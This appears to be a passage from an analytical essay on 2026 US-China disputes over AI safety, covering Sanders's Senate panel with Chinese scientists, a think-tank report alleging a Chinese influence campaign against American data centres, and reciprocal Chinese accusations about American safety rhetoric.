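In CNAS's 2025 report, Drexel also argued that when American leaders dwell on extinction, China can offer developing countries a more attractive vision. Many of these countries want AI for growth and suspect that safety rules will hold them back. His argument is more plausible given which countries joined Beijing's new AI organisation in July 2026. But his objection is to what American leaders stress in public, and he recommended that the United States continue its diplomacy on AI safety more discreetly.

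### The Sanders panel

The dispute over who presented the evidence centres on a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted at the Capitol on 29 April 2026, two weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing. The four panellists were Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that the discussion lasted about 75 minutes and that Zeng and Xue joined online.

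According to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, Krueger compared creating superintelligence to "summoning an alien species" and thought it could happen within five years. Xue said the international community had been "not very effective" in dealing with AI's dangers, which for him included rapid job losses as well as existential risks.

Criticism began before the panel met. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders dismissed complaints from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen about the Chinese guests. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together.

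Bessent wrote on social media that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The week after the panel, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in charge. He evidently accepted that Americans should discuss AI with China, but objected to who was doing it and on whose terms.

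Three weeks after the panel, the Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI), a Washington think tank, published the fullest version of the complaint, Sam Lyman's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The paper describes the panel as the culmination of a foreign influence campaign against American data centres. It traces the campaign through Chinese and Russian state media, American nonprofits funded by the Shanghai-based businessman Neville Roy Singham, and European billionaires' foundations. Much of this material is public and easy to check, but the paper's inferences go considerably beyond it.

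| Subject | What BPI documents | What BPI infers |
|---|---|---|
| Official posts | Zeng heads a Beijing safety institute. Xue is a counsellor of China's cabinet and chairs a science-ministry committee. | They appeared in order to advise Americans to slow their own construction of AI. |
| State media appearances | Zeng wrote for China Daily in 2022 and has appeared in Global Times at least four times since 2023. Xue gave an interview to the state broadcaster CGTN in February 2025. | Both were carrying out state media's "playbook". |
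| Attacks on data centres | CGTN, China Daily and Global Times blamed American data centres for high electricity prices and other problems. | The panel belonged to the same campaign. |
| Foreign money | Twelve groups that oppose data centres received more than $39 million, mainly from Swiss, British and Danish donors. | The donors' money and Beijing's messages serve one policy outcome. |

An audience deserves to know about Zeng's and Xue's government posts, and Sanders did tell his that Zeng belonged to a national Chinese AI committee. But a government post does not show that the government told its holder what to say. Proving that would require evidence of an instruction, a payment for the appearance or a request from an official, and BPI offers none of these. Lyman leaves the question of whether the three channels formally coordinated to tax officials, intelligence agencies and the people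 who enforce the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires those who do political work for a foreign government to register. Prosecutors had charged no organisation in Singham's network under that law.

The timing also fits the theory badly. Sanders introduced his data-centre bill about a month before the panel, so Zeng and Xue's appearance cannot have led to it. Lyman writes that Xue criticised American chip controls on CGTN "less than three months" before the panel, but the gap was 14 months. He also claims that Xue repeated this criticism to the Senate audience, though the only remarks he quotes from the panel are about an "inaccurate narrative" of a race and "safe zones" for cooperation.

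Xue's opposition to chip controls is weak evidence that he is acting under direction. Nvidia, the American company that sells the chips, also opposes the controls for its own reasons, and has called them "misguided", according to Transformer.

Other conclusions in BPI's report also go beyond their evidence. Lyman describes an Indian police accusation that the Chinese government is the paymaster of a Singham-linked outlet, then later treats it as a judicial finding. According to the summary, foreign-tied donors have given American advocacy groups more than $2 billion, and a significant portion now reaches opponents of data centres. The $39 million in the table is about 2% of that total, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different organisations' counts.

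BPI also has interests here, as it campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure, including the data centres that Sanders wants to halt. Lyman was previously public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital-asset and AI infrastructure company, and then Bessent's chief speechwriter. Meta funds the American Edge Project, whose chief executive said that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda push. BPI discloses Lyman's career, just as Concordia AI discloses its consulting fees, but these disclosures don't establish whether either group's work is right.

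Transformer has examined who profits from talk of a race. It reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for general intelligence, and that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch for government money. In 2024, Andreessen's firm paid for a website telling Californians that a safety bill would let China take the lead. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for Sheehan's research, so Transformer's account comes from one side of the argument.

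Zeng's and Xue's work in China is better evidence about their motives than their appearances on CGTN. Xue's committee told Chinese developers, in its 2021 norms, to keep AI under human control, and Zeng runs an institute in Beijing that studies safety. They would have had little reason to do this if their only task were to slow down Americans. Outsiders still cannot rule out that officials let them speak abroad because their message is convenient.

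The charge that Zeng and Xue speak for Beijing is also hard to reconcile with Lee's charge that they are unimportant there. If they are close to the leadership, Americans can learn more about official opinion from their warnings, although a government can spread a fear it does not share. If they are marginal, their warnings reveal little about Beijing's views and they make poor instruments of its policy, so a critic who makes both charges has to explain how they could still be useful to Beijing in Washington.

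Xue's account of how carefully China regulates AI deserves the same caution from American listeners as any adviser's description of his own government. The technical argument that advanced AI may escape control is different, because anyone can examine it and because Tegmark and Krueger, who hold no Chinese government posts, make it too.

### Sacks on China's missing "doomers"

In September 2026 Sacks, by then a White House science and technology adviser, added a comparison. Siegel (2026), in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, reports that he pointed to the absence of "doomer" groups in China as a sign that the American campaign for a pause was artificial. ("Psy-op" is short for psychological operation, and people now use it loosely for any message they think is insincere.)

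This is wrong if it means that nobody in China organises around extreme AI risk. Andrew Yao, Zeng and others set up an association whose launch document referred to catastrophic and existential risks, and Concordia AI has worked on the subject for years. In *On Social Reality in China*, alkjash (2026) names three smaller, recent efforts to raise awareness of AI safety or share related ideas in China, and hopes they will help make an international pause possible.

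The claim is much closer to the truth if it refers to public campaigns to stop AI. Huang Tiejun once signed a call for a pause, but China has no well-known counterpart to the American groups that lobby and protest for a halt. AI also meets much less resistance in China than in the United States, according to an article in the national security publication Lawfare.

Even so, Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow. Chinese law limits independent organisations, and censors have removed posts about subjects as ordinary as self-driving car crashes. A movement to halt a national priority would struggle to form there even if many people supported it. China also has no independent trade unions, but that doesn't prove that American unions are a foreign invention. The absence of Chinese pause groups reflects both public opinion and politics in China, and it is hard to separate the two. It is almost no evidence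 of who started the American groups.

### The same accusation in reverse

Chinese commentators make much the same accusation against Americans. In Siegel's article, Sheehan describes a common claim in Chinese state media that Americans invoke AI safety to dictate how China and other countries may use advanced technology, while American companies go unregulated. On 30 August an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster argued that Washington could not sincerely want to restrain other countries' "dangerous capabilities" when it had not subjected its own companies to real scrutiny. After Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Global Times alleged a "hidden agenda" to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers and control over the rules.

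Chinese suspicion also takes milder forms. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, an essay in the newsletter China Tech Bite, presented the American debate as a contest among companies, investors and politicians over what counts as "safety", which makes the warnings a bid for power whether or not China is the target. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argued that Beijing wants an equal seat when countries set AI standards. According to Thorbecke, Xi combined both ideas in a July speech that called for human control over AI and opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

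The Chinese accusation has some basis in what Americans have written. Amodei's proposal kept the chip controls, and Drexel recommended such controls in 2023 specifically to keep dangerous abilities out of Chinese hands. People who hold this view say openly that safety and containment go together. But the evidence doesn't show a hidden purpose. Someone who believes that China is the most likely source of an AI disaster can sincerely want to limit its chips for safety's sake.

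BPI's case has the same structure. Chinese state media attack American data centres while, according to BPI, the Chinese state cuts the energy bills of its own large AI data centres by as much as half. That hypocrisy is documented, but there is no evidence for the further claim that China secretly directs scientists, senators and environmental groups.

Siegel does not try to settle whether any of these accusations is true, but reports Sheehan's explanation for why they are so alike. According to Sheehan, leaders in each country know that their own public debate is a jumble of competing opinions, but they see a single coordinated plan in the other country.

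Siegel also offers a precedent from the Cold War. In 1982 Ronald Reagan claimed that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement for a nuclear freeze. A Soviet-backed organisation had funded some Western peace groups, but the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said Soviet agents had "no significant influence" on the movement. In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each country inspect the other's sites. Siegel cautions that nuclear weapons are a poor analogy for AI because private companies own most AI.

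Suspicion can still do damage even if it doesn't prevent a treaty. In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese industrial policy, argues that Chinese policymakers must come to see AI safety as their own priority rather than a foreign demand. He thinks this happened with climate change, which Beijing began to take seriously in the late 2000s.

American rhetoric can make that change harder. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said that opening line had made life very difficult for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.
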